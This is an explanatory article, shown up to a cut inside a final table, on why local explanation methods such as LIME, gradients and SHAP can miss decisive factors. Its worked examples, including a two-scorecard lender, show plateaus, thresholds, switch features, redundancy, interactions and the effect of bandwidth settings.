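# What local explanations of AI decisions miss: influential factors outside the sampled region

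## What does a local explanation examine?

Many tools explain a single decision of a machine-learning model by changing the input slightly and recording what happens to the output. If a factor would change the decision only when altered by a larger amount, such a tool may give it no weight, and readers of the explanation will see no sign that anything is missing.

Models of this kind help decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview. Some contain millions of parameters, and an applicant (or, usually, an engineer) cannot work out from them why the model refused a particular person. Researchers therefore often treat the model as a black box, sending it inputs and reading its outputs without inspecting its workings. Each input is a list of features, such as an applicant's income or the words in a text. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, while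 a local explanation concerns one input. The usual argument for local explanations is that a complex model rarely has a short description that is accurate everywhere, but its behaviour over a small enough region may be simple enough to write down.

The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited it, as Knab, Marton and colleagues found in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). In an early demonstration, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94 per cent of unseen posts right. LIME revealed a problem that the accuracy figure alone would have hidden. Its list of influential words for one of those posts included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion.

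### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME approximates the black box near one input with a much simpler model, called the surrogate, and presents the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

1. List the words in the text and make altered copies by deleting some of them. LIME chooses at random both how many words to keep and which ones.
2. Run every altered copy through the black box and record the output, for instance the probability of "Atheism".
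3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original text.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the presence or absence of each word, so that errors on heavily weighted copies cost more. This model may use only K words. LIME picks them with the lasso, a regression technique that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits the coefficients of the chosen words by least squares.
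5. Show the user those words and their coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole thing as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

x is the input being explained and ξ(x) is its explanation. The black box is f, and g is a candidate surrogate from a set G of simple models. Each altered input appears both as z, the form the black box accepts, and as z′, a row of ones and zeros that marks which words remain. The sum runs over all the altered inputs. D is a distance (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images), and σ is the bandwidth, which sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. Ω(g) penalises complexity; for text it is infinite if g uses more than K words.

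The weight πₓ(z) makes the explanation local. An altered input at distance σ gets a weight of about 0.37, one at 2σ gets 0.018, and one at 3σ gets roughly 0.0001. If the black box's output jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere beyond 3σ, the surrogate can miss the jump completely and its loss will barely change, unless the distant samples outnumber the near ones by thousands to one.

Altered copies made by deleting words contain only words from the original text. A word that the text lacks therefore can't get a coefficient, even if adding it would reverse the classification.

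### The sampled region and the weighted region

The neighbourhood of an explanation depends on where the altered inputs lie and how much weight each one gets. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) distinguish between enforcing locality when sampling and enforcing it when fitting the surrogate. LIME, as described in its original paper, relies on the fitting step. The paper's explanatory figure shows samples near and far from the explained input, with the far ones drawn small to indicate their low weight.

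For tables of data, such as loan applications, the sampling is hardly local. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe LIME's default code in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The code splits each feature's values in the training data at the quartiles, which gives four bins with a quarter of the data in each. To make an altered input, it picks one of the four bins at random for each feature, then draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. For each feature, the surrogate uses only a 1 if the altered input falls in the same bin as the explained one, and a 0 otherwise. Two applicants who share every bin therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Because the code draws each feature independently, the samples lose any correlation between features such as income and debt, and some may describe applicants who are very unlikely to exist.

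Published accounts conflict on where LIME centres its samples. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) says that LIME samples from a normal distribution centred on the explained input. Laugel and colleagues say that it uses the mean and spread of the whole data set, wherever the explained input lies, and *Green LIME* (2025) also takes the spread from the training data. The LIME library's documentation resolves the disagreement about centring, because it lists centring on the explained input as an option that is off by default. The other defaults it lists for tables are 5,000 altered inputs, a ridge regression (linear regression with a mild penalty on large coefficients) as the surrogate, and at most ten features in the result.

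So locality has to come from the weights. Once the code has sorted values into bins, distance depends only on how many features fall in a different bin. If an altered input differs from the explained one in k of its d features, its weight is exp(−k / 2ν²), where ν is the bandwidth, which the library sets to 0.75√d. An altered applicant who shares no bin with the real one therefore gets a weight of 0.41, whatever the number of features, compared with 1 for an applicant who shares every bin. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as √(0.75d), which would make the weight 0.51.) With ten features, the weighting raises the share of samples that match the applicant on any given feature only from 25 per cent to about 27.

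With its default settings, tabular LIME is not very local, and it is prone to the reverse of the error described at the start, in which features that matter over the whole data set hide the ones that matter nearby. Laugel and colleagues found this when they used the default library to explain a random forest trained on "half-moons", an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents. The boundaries that LIME fitted for three widely separated points had similar slopes, although the forest's own boundary ran in different directions near each of them.

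A narrow bandwidth has the opposite effect. *s-LIME* (2022) examines an explanation with a bandwidth of 0.1 and finds that most of the weight falls on the explained input itself. Almost all the other samples have no influence, and the surrogate becomes a constant. The samples still cover a wide region, but the explanation reflects almost none of it. Whatever the bandwidth, readers need the weights as well as the sampled inputs to tell what an explanation examined.

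### Gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

LIME is one of many methods that produce attributions, numbers that express how much each feature contributed to a decision. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sort these methods by their assumptions and conclude that every method makes some. LIME's key assumption is the distribution of altered inputs, because it determines what counts as local. Other common explanations use different inputs.

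A gradient explanation lists the partial derivatives of the black box at the explained input. Each derivative measures how fast the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient depends only on the immediate surroundings of the input, so it is zero if the output is flat there, even if the output changes abruptly farther away. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, class LIME as a variant of the gradient in practice. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that when the black box is linear, the coefficients of a slightly simplified version of tabular LIME are, on average, proportional to the partial derivatives. For other models, LIME's sorting of feature values into bins obscures the connection.

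SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides up the gap between the output for this input and the average output over a reference data set, the baseline. Begin with every feature unknown, so that the prediction is the average output. Then fix the features one at a time at the explained input's values, each time averaging the output over the features still unknown, and note how far the average moves. The movement credited to a feature depends on the order, so SHAP takes the mean over all possible orders:

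φⱼ = Σ ( |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S with j) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average output with the features in S fixed. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution reduces to the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. An applicant with average income therefore gets an attribution of zero for income, however large the coefficient.

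The usual version of SHAP treats the features as independent. It feeds the black box hybrids that combine some of the applicant's values with values from other people in the data, who may be very unlike the applicant. Lundberg and Lee also showed that a regression of LIME's form produces SHAP's numbers if it uses a particular set of weights. Those weights do not fall steadily with distance from the applicant. A hybrid that keeps one of the applicant's ten values gets the same weight as one that keeps nine.

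Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a decision with a rule called an anchor. The explained input satisfies the rule's conditions, and when other inputs satisfy them too, the black box gives the same output with at least a chosen probability, which the paper sets at 0.95. The rule's precision is this probability, and its coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy the conditions. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, they found the rule that a FICO credit score of 649 or below means "bad loan". To test a candidate rule on tabular data, the algorithm keeps the conditions fixed and takes all the other values together from one row of a validation data set. The precision therefore covers inputs at any distance from the explained one, provided they satisfy the rule, but it does not measure what the model does with inputs that break it.

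A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refused an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 but would have accepted the applicant at £45,000. The nearest counterfactual is the closest input with a different output, where "closest" depends on the chosen measure of distance. The search moves outward from the explained input until the decision changes, so inputs farther away do not affect the explanation. Günther and colleagues point out that, in practice, software uses heuristic searches, which may return an input that changes the decision but is not the closest one.

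Explanation methods can therefore disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some of that disagreement may be error, but two methods can also disagree because they correctly measure different quantities.

### Three meanings of "consequential"

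When someone calls a factor consequential, they may mean that a small change in it, starting from this input, would change the output sharply. They may instead mean that a realistic change in it, perhaps a large one, would have a large effect on this case, or that the factor accounts for much of the variation in the model's outputs across the population. Wachter and colleagues were using the second meaning when they warned that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report, since its relevance also depends on whether the person can alter the variable and how likely the change is in the real world.

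An invented lender keeps the meanings apart. It looks at income, debt and length of credit history, and it approves any applicant who scores at least 50. With income and debt in thousands of pounds, it uses one of two scorecards:

- credit history of 24 months or more: score = 40 + income − debt
- credit history under 24 months: score = 30 + 0.5 × income − 2 × debt

Credit history appears in neither formula. It is a switch feature, one whose value selects which rule the model applies.

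In this example, an applicant has an income of £30,000, a debt of £8,000 and 12 months of credit history. The short-history scorecard gives 30 + 15 − 16 = 29, and the lender refuses. Over the next year, the applicant could raise their income to £36,000, pay off the whole debt, or wait until the credit history reaches 24 months. In the assumed population, incomes average £40,000 with a standard deviation of £20,000, debts average £10,000 with a standard deviation of £5,000, and 5 per cent of applicants have short histories. The three features are independent. The last column of the table shows the typical spread in the score (the square root of the average variance) when one feature is redrawn at random from the population and the other two keep their values.

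| Feature | Effect of a small change, at this applicant | Effect of the feasible change | Spread across the population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | +0.5 points per £1,000 | +3 points | 19.6 points |
| Debt | −2 points per £1,000 | +16 points | 5.4 points |
| Credit history | 0 points per month | +33 points | 9.1 points |

Debt ranks first in the column for small changes, credit history in the column for feasible changes, and income in the column for the population. A gradient explanation reproduces the small-change column exactly, so it would lead the applicant to focus on the debt. But clearing the debt raises the score only to 45, and adding the pay rise brings it to 48, which is still a refusal. Waiting a year with income and debt unchanged raises the score to 62.

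Laugel and colleagues suggest that features near the root of a decision tree, where it makes its first splits, have a more global influence than features near the leaves. A decision tree for this lender would split on credit history first. But credit history ranks below income in the population column, because 95 per cent of applicants fall on the same side of that split.

### The limit in the original LIME paper

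Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity", using fidelity to mean how closely the surrogate agrees with the black box. Their reason was that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. They also warned that a linear surrogate may fail even locally if the black box is highly non-linear near the input. They said a single explanation was "not sufficient" for judging the whole model, and proposed SP-LIME, a procedure that selects a small set of explained cases that together cover the important features.

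They tested LIME on book and DVD reviews, with sparse logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any one review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of the words the models used. A decision tree is made of switches, so LIME can evidently detect a switch when deleting words is enough to flip it.

Two years later, in the anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that explanations from LIME, their own method, don't indicate what "local region" they cover. They showed a sentence in which the word "not" pushed a sentiment model towards "positive", and noted that a reader might wrongly expect the same effect in another sentence.

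The 2016 warning is about the difference between a single case and the whole model. It applies to income in the table above, which matters a great deal across the population but only modestly for this applicant. But it doesn't cover credit history, which has a gradient of exactly zero even though changing it would turn this applicant's refusal into an approval.

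## How can a decisive factor leave no trace near the decision?

A factor is decisive here if a realistic change in it, alone or together with others, would alter this particular decision. In the lender example, credit history had a slope of zero because a change of a few months left the applicant on the same scorecard. A model's output can be flat around an input for other reasons too, and the reason determines whether larger changes to one feature at a time will expose a decisive factor. Some decisive factors stay hidden however far a tool moves any single feature.

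### Plateaus

An output may rise with a feature and then stop rising. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A model with a single input, x, might compute 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function common in neural networks that keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The model's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for every larger x. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a gradient explanation gives x no weight, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

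A method that samples x between 1 and 3 does no better. Every output it records is 1, so the best-fitting line is horizontal. x can get weight only if some samples fall below 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the example to argue for a requirement they call sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in only one feature, and the model gives them different outputs, then that feature should get a non-zero attribution. Gradients violate this requirement. Integrated gradients, the method they propose, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1.

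Plateaus are common in classifiers because most convert an internal score s into a probability with a curve that flattens at both ends, such as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If one feature raises s from 0 to 8, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9997, and the slope of the curve falls from 0.25 to about 0.0003. The gradients of the features that produced a prediction therefore shrink as its probability approaches 0 or 1. An engineer can avoid this particular plateau by explaining s instead of the probability.

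A flat feature also affects the rest of the explanation, because features that still have a slope move up the ranking. Sundararajan and colleagues report that gradients end up highlighting irrelevant features, and give an image of a fireboat as an example.

### Thresholds

A feature may also have no effect until it passes a threshold. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) plots the output of one unit of a neural network, ReLU(x − 10). The output is zero for every x up to 10 and rises from there. At x = 3, no change smaller than 7 has any effect, but raising x to 15 produces an output of 5.

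An input below a threshold looks the same locally as one on a plateau, because the output is flat around both. On the plateau, x has already produced the output, whereas below the threshold it has contributed nothing yet. If the baseline is 0, the sensitivity requirement is met there even if x gets no weight, because the output is the same at 0 and at 3. An explanation that leaves x out may satisfy someone who asks why the output is zero, but someone who wants to know what would change the output needs to know about the threshold.

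*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) similarly points out that a ReLU inside a network can carry information even when its output and gradient are both zero. Later layers may depend on the fact that its input was too low to activate it.

Explanations can also change abruptly at a threshold, even when the output barely changes. One common method multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. Shrikumar and colleagues apply it to a unit that outputs zero when its input x is at most 10 and x − 10 otherwise. At x = 9.99, the method gives zero credit to both x and the unit's built-in offset. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but x gets a credit of 10.01 and the offset gets −10.

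### Switches and the two-scorecard lender

The lender with income, debt and credit history used the same two features in both of its formulas. A cleaner version comes from Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, who tested explanation methods on a function whose two formulas have no features in common. Recast as a lender, it works like this:

- x6 below 0: score = x1 + x2
- x6 at 0 or above: score = x3 + x4

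Every feature lies between −1 and 1, and the lender approves anyone who scores above 0. The switch feature, x6, could be a rescaled length of credit history, as before. From here on, "the two-scorecard lender" refers to this lender.

One applicant has x1 = −0.5, x2 = −0.4, x3 = 0.6, x4 = 0.7 and x6 = −0.8. Since x6 is negative, the score is −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9, and the lender refuses.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Slope of the score | Largest gain from this feature alone | Score after that change |
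| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | −0.5 | 1 | +1.5 | 0.6 |
| x2 | −0.4 | 1 | +1.4 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| x4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| x6 | −0.8 | 0 | +2.2 | 1.3 |

No other single feature can raise the score as much as x6, and its slope is zero. It also needs the smallest move to reverse the refusal. Raising x6 by 0.8 is enough, while x1 or x2 would have to rise by more than 0.9. A linear surrogate fitted to samples that all have x6 below 0 would recover the slopes in the table exactly, including the zero. (How many samples cross to the other scorecard depends on the size of the neighbourhood.)

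The gain of 2.2 is the difference between the two formulas for this applicant, 1.3 − (−0.9). In general, if a model applies rule A below some value of a switch feature and rule B above it, crossing that value changes the output by B(x) − A(x). The slopes on the A side don't depend on B, so they can't indicate the size or direction of that change. For another applicant, whose x1 + x2 equals x3 + x4, crossing wouldn't change the output.

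Amoukou and Brunel's function also has an input x5 that appears in neither formula. Its slope is zero too, so the slopes don't distinguish the feature that selects the scorecard from one that affects nobody.

All of these slopes describe the score. If a tool has access only to the decision, "approve" or "refuse", every feature has a slope of zero for this applicant, because very small changes don't reverse the refusal.

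#### Is the zero a mistake?

The calculation is correct, but researchers disagree about whether a local explanation should include the switch. Amoukou and Brunel define the locally important features as those with non-zero coefficients in the formula that applies. They excluded x6 when scoring the methods because it could also count as globally important, so their results don't measure how often a method misses the switch. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026), by contrast, uses test data with eleven features, one of which selects the rule, and counts that feature as relevant to every case. It also warns that the feature may get only a small contribution when the neighbourhood lies within one regime (a region where a single rule applies).

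An explanation that leaves out the switch lets an engineer check the arithmetic of one scorecard, but it doesn't tell an applicant what the refusal depended on. Amoukou and Brunel's own mathematics shows how much the switch, x6, matters. They calculate how far the model's output moves when one feature's value is unknown and the output is averaged over all of that feature's possible values. For applicants with x6 below 0, the mean squared movement is 1/3 for each of x1, x2 and x6. For the refused applicant, the same calculation gives 0.25 for x1, 0.16 for x2 and 1.21 for x6.

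*REALM* (2026) fits a separate linear model in each regime. It explains a prediction by both giving the attributions within the regime and describing the gate that selects the regime.

#### Switches in real models

Lenders use several scorecards. According to *Does segmentation always improve model performance in credit scoring?*, they often expect better predictions if they divide customers into groups, commonly with a decision tree, and build a scorecard for each. The credit-scoring tables that the Federal Reserve prepared for a report to Congress cover three scorecards, labelled "thin", "clean" and "major derogatory". In one of those tables, 28.6 per cent of non-Hispanic white people and 62.6 per cent of Black people fall under the "major derogatory" scorecard. An explanation of scores that left out the choice of scorecard would miss this large difference between the groups.

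Neural networks made of ReLUs have a similar structure. As Amoukou and Brunel note, these networks divide the possible inputs into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. The switch between formulas is more gradual than the lender's, because the output never jumps at a border. After an input crosses into a new region, the output changes at a different rate, so a large difference builds up only with distance from the border.

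### Redundancy

Sometimes either of two features is enough to produce the output. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this with the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still certainly 1, so a method that hides one value at a time rates both as irrelevant and leaves the result unexplained. The paper calls this approach "myopic".

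If a lender requires either a guarantor or collateral, and an applicant has both, an explanation of this kind would give no weight to either. The applicant could give up one of them and still get the loan, but would lose it by giving up both.

Shrikumar and colleagues draw a small neural network with the same behaviour. Its output is 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), which is the plateau formula with the sum of two inputs in place of x. At i₁ = i₂ = 1 the sum is 2. Setting either input to 0 reduces the sum to 1, the edge of the plateau, and the output stays at 1. Setting both to 0 reduces the output to 0. The slopes at i₁ = i₂ = 1 are also zero, so neither gradients nor removing one input at a time detects the inputs' influence.

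Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy is to hide every possible subset of the features. With both values hidden, and 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the expected result is 3/4. Revealing either value raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 1/8. SHAP later used the same formula. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) repeats the example and concludes that a method has to change all subsets of the features to avoid the problem.

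LIME deletes several words at once, so it can detect redundancy too, but the signal weakens quickly as the number of redundant features grows. Suppose any one of m words is enough to produce a "positive" classification, each altered copy keeps each word with probability one half, and all copies have equal weight. A linear surrogate then gives each word a coefficient of 2¹⁻ᵐ. With two such words, the coefficient is 0.5. With ten, it is about 0.002, because only one copy in 1,024, or about five in 5,000, lacks all ten words.

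### Combinations

Two features may also have a large effect together even though neither has any effect alone. A simple example is the product f = x1 × x2, evaluated at x1 = x2 = 0. Both slopes are zero there, and raising either feature alone, even to 100, leaves the output at 0. Raising both to 1 gives an output of 1. Statisticians call this an interaction. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a case where the effect of changing two factors differs from the sum of their individual effects.

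Combinations and redundancy are closely related. If a lender approves only people with both a steady job and no recent default, an applicant who fails both tests gains nothing by fixing one of them. The applicant needs a combination of changes to get approved because the lender has two redundant reasons to refuse, each sufficient on its own.

Faculty, an AI company, gives an engineering example in its blog post *Getting explainability right part 2*. A factory machine is certain to stop if its generator and back-up generator both fail. If an analyst starts with both working and simulates the failure of one at a time, neither failure has any effect. In other models, the separate effects are small but not zero. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) examines a model that links two medical tests to a disease. The probability of disease barely changes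 when the probability of one positive test rises, but it increases steeply when both probabilities rise.

Factors also interact in the two-scorecard lender. Lowering the refused applicant's x3 from 0.6 to −1 has no effect on its own, and raising x6 to 0 on its own adds 2.2 to the score. Making both changes gives a score of −1 + 0.7 = −0.3, a gain of only 0.6, and the lender still refuses. An applicant who has learned that x6 matters therefore also needs to know about x3 and x4, which both currently have zero slope.

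Even when it is clear how factors combine to produce an output, people can divide the credit among them differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), with x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit for the output of 1 to x1, while the averaging over orders that SHAP uses assigns 1/2 to each. They call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

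### What larger changes reveal

The table compares three kinds of change for each mechanism. Its entries show how far the output moves.

| Mechanism and starting point | Very small change in one feature | Large change in one feature | Large change in two features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau: 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | 0 | −1 (x to 0) | only one feature |
| Threshold: ReLU(x − 10) at x = 3 | 0 | +5 (x to 15) | only one feature |
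| Switch: x6 for the refused applicant | 0 | +2.2 (x6 to 0) | +0.6 (x6 to 0, x3 to −1) |
| Redundancy: 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 (both to 0) |
| Combination: x1 × x2 at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | +1 (both to 1) |

Sampling a wider neighbourhood reveals plateaus, thresholds and switches if it reaches the point where the output changes. It doesn't reveal redundancy or combinations if the tool still changes one feature at a time. For the refused applicant, a tool that tried every value of each feature separately would find x6 but still report that x3 and x4 have no effect.

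Some explanation methods, including the gradient, work one feature at a time. Shrikumar and colleagues mention one that covers up segments of an image in turn and another that introduces virtual mutations at individual positions in a DNA sequence.

The limitation is familiar from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a mathematical model's output responds to its inputs. As *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) points out, one-at-a-time variation cannot account for interactions because it never changes two parameters together. Saltelli and colleagues represent all possible inputs as a cube with the starting point at its centre. Moving one factor at a time to its limit reaches the centres of the faces but never a corner, so all the points visited lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube in three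 dimensions but only 0.25 per cent in ten, which leaves more than 99.75 per cent of the space unexplored.

That percentage measures how much of the space the method skips, not how many effects it misses. If every feature adds its own separate amount to the output, varying one feature at a time over its full range finds every effect. But someone querying a black box doesn't know in advance whether it has this form, and can't find out by varying one feature at a time.

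Analysts still often vary one factor at a time. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of work on valuing flexible investments, calls this the simplest and most common way to conduct a sensitivity analysis. Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the practice persists, and one applies directly to explanations of AI decisions. If only one factor changed, any change in the output must have come from that factor. When a tool changes several features together, its results can't be interpreted this simply.

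It also has to cover many more possibilities. Ten features have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Sampling subsets at random keeps the number of queries manageable but can miss rare combinations, as with the ten redundant words.

The form of the surrogate can introduce a further error. The best linear fit to x1 × x2 over the four combinations of 0 and 1 gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5. This correctly identifies both features, but it implies that raising only one of them from (0, 0) to 1 would add half a point, when it would add nothing. Faculty similarly objects that LIME underestimates the joint effect of the two generators because a linear formula has no term for it.

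Effects can also cancel when the neighbourhood is widened. Amoukou and Brunel mention a function that equals x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when x1 is negative. Near an input with x1 = 0.5, a linear surrogate correctly gives x2 a coefficient of 1 but misses x1, which determines the sign of that effect. Over the full range from −1 to 1, with both features varying independently, the positive and negative halves cancel and both coefficients are zero, so the surrogate now misses both features. *Interactions and computer experiments* compares methods that use infinitesimal, finite and global changes. It concludes that no single method can always identify how an interaction arises, and recommends using methods at several scales together.

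## How large should the sampled region be, and where should it lie?

A switch feature can get weight only if some of the samples fall on the other side of its switch point. The applicant whom the two-scorecard lender refused has x6 = −0.8 and would move to the other scorecard at x6 = 0. Suppose a tool makes 5,000 altered copies of this applicant by adding independent, normally distributed noise to each feature, ignoring the limits of −1 and 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the switch point is eight standard deviations away, so in practice none of the 5,000 will cross it. About 19 will cross if the standard deviation is 0.3, and about 793 if it is 0.8.

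### What a linear fit sees

The table gives the coefficients of a linear surrogate fitted to those samples with equal weights, leaving aside sampling noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Samples that cross the switch | x1 and x2 (each) | x3 and x4 (each) | x6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 793 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

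At 0.1, every sample stays on the applicant's own scorecard, so x6 gets a weight of zero. At 0.3, the 19 crossings give x6 less than a tenth of the weight of x1 or x2, so a reader would probably take it for a minor factor. Chance also matters with so few crossings. If the tool drew 500 samples instead of 5,000, about one run in seven would contain no crossings.

With this kind of noise, the coefficient of x6 equals the jump between the two scorecards, 2.2 for this applicant, times the density of the samples at the switch point:

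coefficient of x6 = 2.2 · φ(0.8 / s) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise and φ is the standard bell curve. A small s puts almost no samples near the switch point, while a large s spreads them thinly over a wide range. The coefficient peaks at 0.67 when s = 0.8, which is exactly the distance to the switch. At every value of s, x6 has a smaller coefficient than x1 and x2, although it can raise this applicant's score by more than either of them. An explanation that lists only the two largest coefficients leaves out the switch at every width.

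The size of the coefficient is also misleading. A coefficient of 0.67 implies that raising x6 from −0.8 to 0 would add 0.53 to the score, but it would actually add 2.2. A straight line can't represent a jump, so the fit spreads the jump over the whole sampled range.

### How the bandwidth can erase a feature

LIME samples widely and uses weights to make the samples local. In their first analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg studied this approach for a linear black box. They assumed normally distributed samples and weights based on straight-line distance, but kept LIME's sorting of values into bins. They found that the coefficients are proportional to the gradient, but that the constant of proportionality depends on the bandwidth and can be zero.

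At a very small bandwidth, the surrogate becomes a constant, as in the *s-LIME* example, because all samples in the applicant's own bins are identical inputs to it.

A feature can also vanish at a moderate bandwidth. Weighting moves the centre of the neighbourhood as well as shrinking it. If a feature has mean m and standard deviation s in the data, and the explained input has the value x, the weighted samples behave like samples centred at

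c = (ν² · m + s² · x) / (ν² + s²)

where ν is the bandwidth. With a tiny bandwidth, c is close to x, and as the bandwidth grows, c slides towards the mean of the data.

The surrogate then compares the average output for samples inside the applicant's bin with the average output for samples outside it. If c falls exactly at the midpoint of the bin, the samples outside balance each other, the two averages are equal, and the coefficient is zero however strongly the feature affects the output. For a bin with midpoint b, this happens at

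ν² = s² · (x − b) / (b − m)

provided that b lies between m and x. Take a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an input with the value 0.5. Its quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.674, so b is 0.337, and the feature disappears at a bandwidth of about 0.69.

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on f = 10x1 − 10x2, with ten features in total and 10,000 samples per run. At a bandwidth of 1, LIME gave x1 a coefficient of about 11.4 and x2 about −4.1, although the two slopes have the same magnitude. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the explanation omitted x2 but still included x1. The slope of x2 is equally large everywhere, so a rule that applies only far from the input can't explain the omission.

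Garreau and von Luxburg's follow-up, which analyses the default code, partly corrects this picture. With the default weights, which count shared bins, the bandwidth has no effect on the coefficients of a linear black box. The number of bins does, because the coefficient of a feature with slope λ is

λ · (mean of the applicant's bin − average of the means of the other bins)

If a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A value just above 0 falls in the third bin, and the feature's coefficient is 3.3λ. Five bins have means of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The same value then falls in the middle bin, and the coefficient is 0. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed from four bins to five on a ten-feature linear model, every coefficient fell close to zero.

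For non-linear models, the bandwidth matters in the default version too. As the bandwidth approaches zero, all the coefficients shrink to zero, and before that their signs can change. In a model trained on wine measurements, one feature's coefficient was negative at some bandwidths and positive at others. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore advise a large bandwidth, which keeps the coefficients from shrinking to zero but makes the explanation less local.

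### Which default?

The default bandwidth is 0.75√d in a copy of LIME's source file, *lime tabular*, but published descriptions differ. Software built on LIME may use another value. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper in a toolkit for explaining models, passes a fixed bandwidth of 25 to the LIME explainer. RapidMiner's *Local Interpretation (LIME)*, part of a commercial data-analysis program, uses 0.2 times the square root of the number of attributes.

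The next table shows how much the differences matter with ten features. The last column puts each bandwidth into the library's weighting formula.

| Source | Default for d features | Value at d = 10 | Weight of a sample that shares no bin with the applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *lime tabular* and Laugel and colleagues | 0.75√d | 2.37 | 0.41 |
| Garreau and von Luxburg, follow-up | √(0.75d) | 2.74 | 0.51 |
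| Garreau and von Luxburg, first analysis | 0.75d | 7.5 | 0.91 |
| *s-LIME* | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.0001 |
| DIANNA | 25 | 25 | 0.99 |
| RapidMiner | 0.2√d | 0.63 | 0.000004 |

Two analysts who both report using "LIME with default settings" may have examined very different regions. At a bandwidth of 25, LIME weights the sampled points almost equally, so the explanation is nearly global.

The library's own default is wide enough to change the result for the lender completely. Assume that applicants spread evenly between −1 and 1 on all six features, that the tool explains the score, and that x1 = −0.5 counts as part of the lowest quarter. On average, default tabular LIME would then give these coefficients to the refused applicant:

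| Feature | Applicant's value | Default LIME coefficient | Slope of the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | −0.5 | −0.52 | 1 |
| x2 | −0.4 | −0.17 | 1 |
| x3 | 0.6 | +0.48 | 0 |
| x4 | 0.7 | +0.48 | 0 |
| x5 | any | 0 | 0 |
| x6 | −0.8 | −0.06 | 0 |

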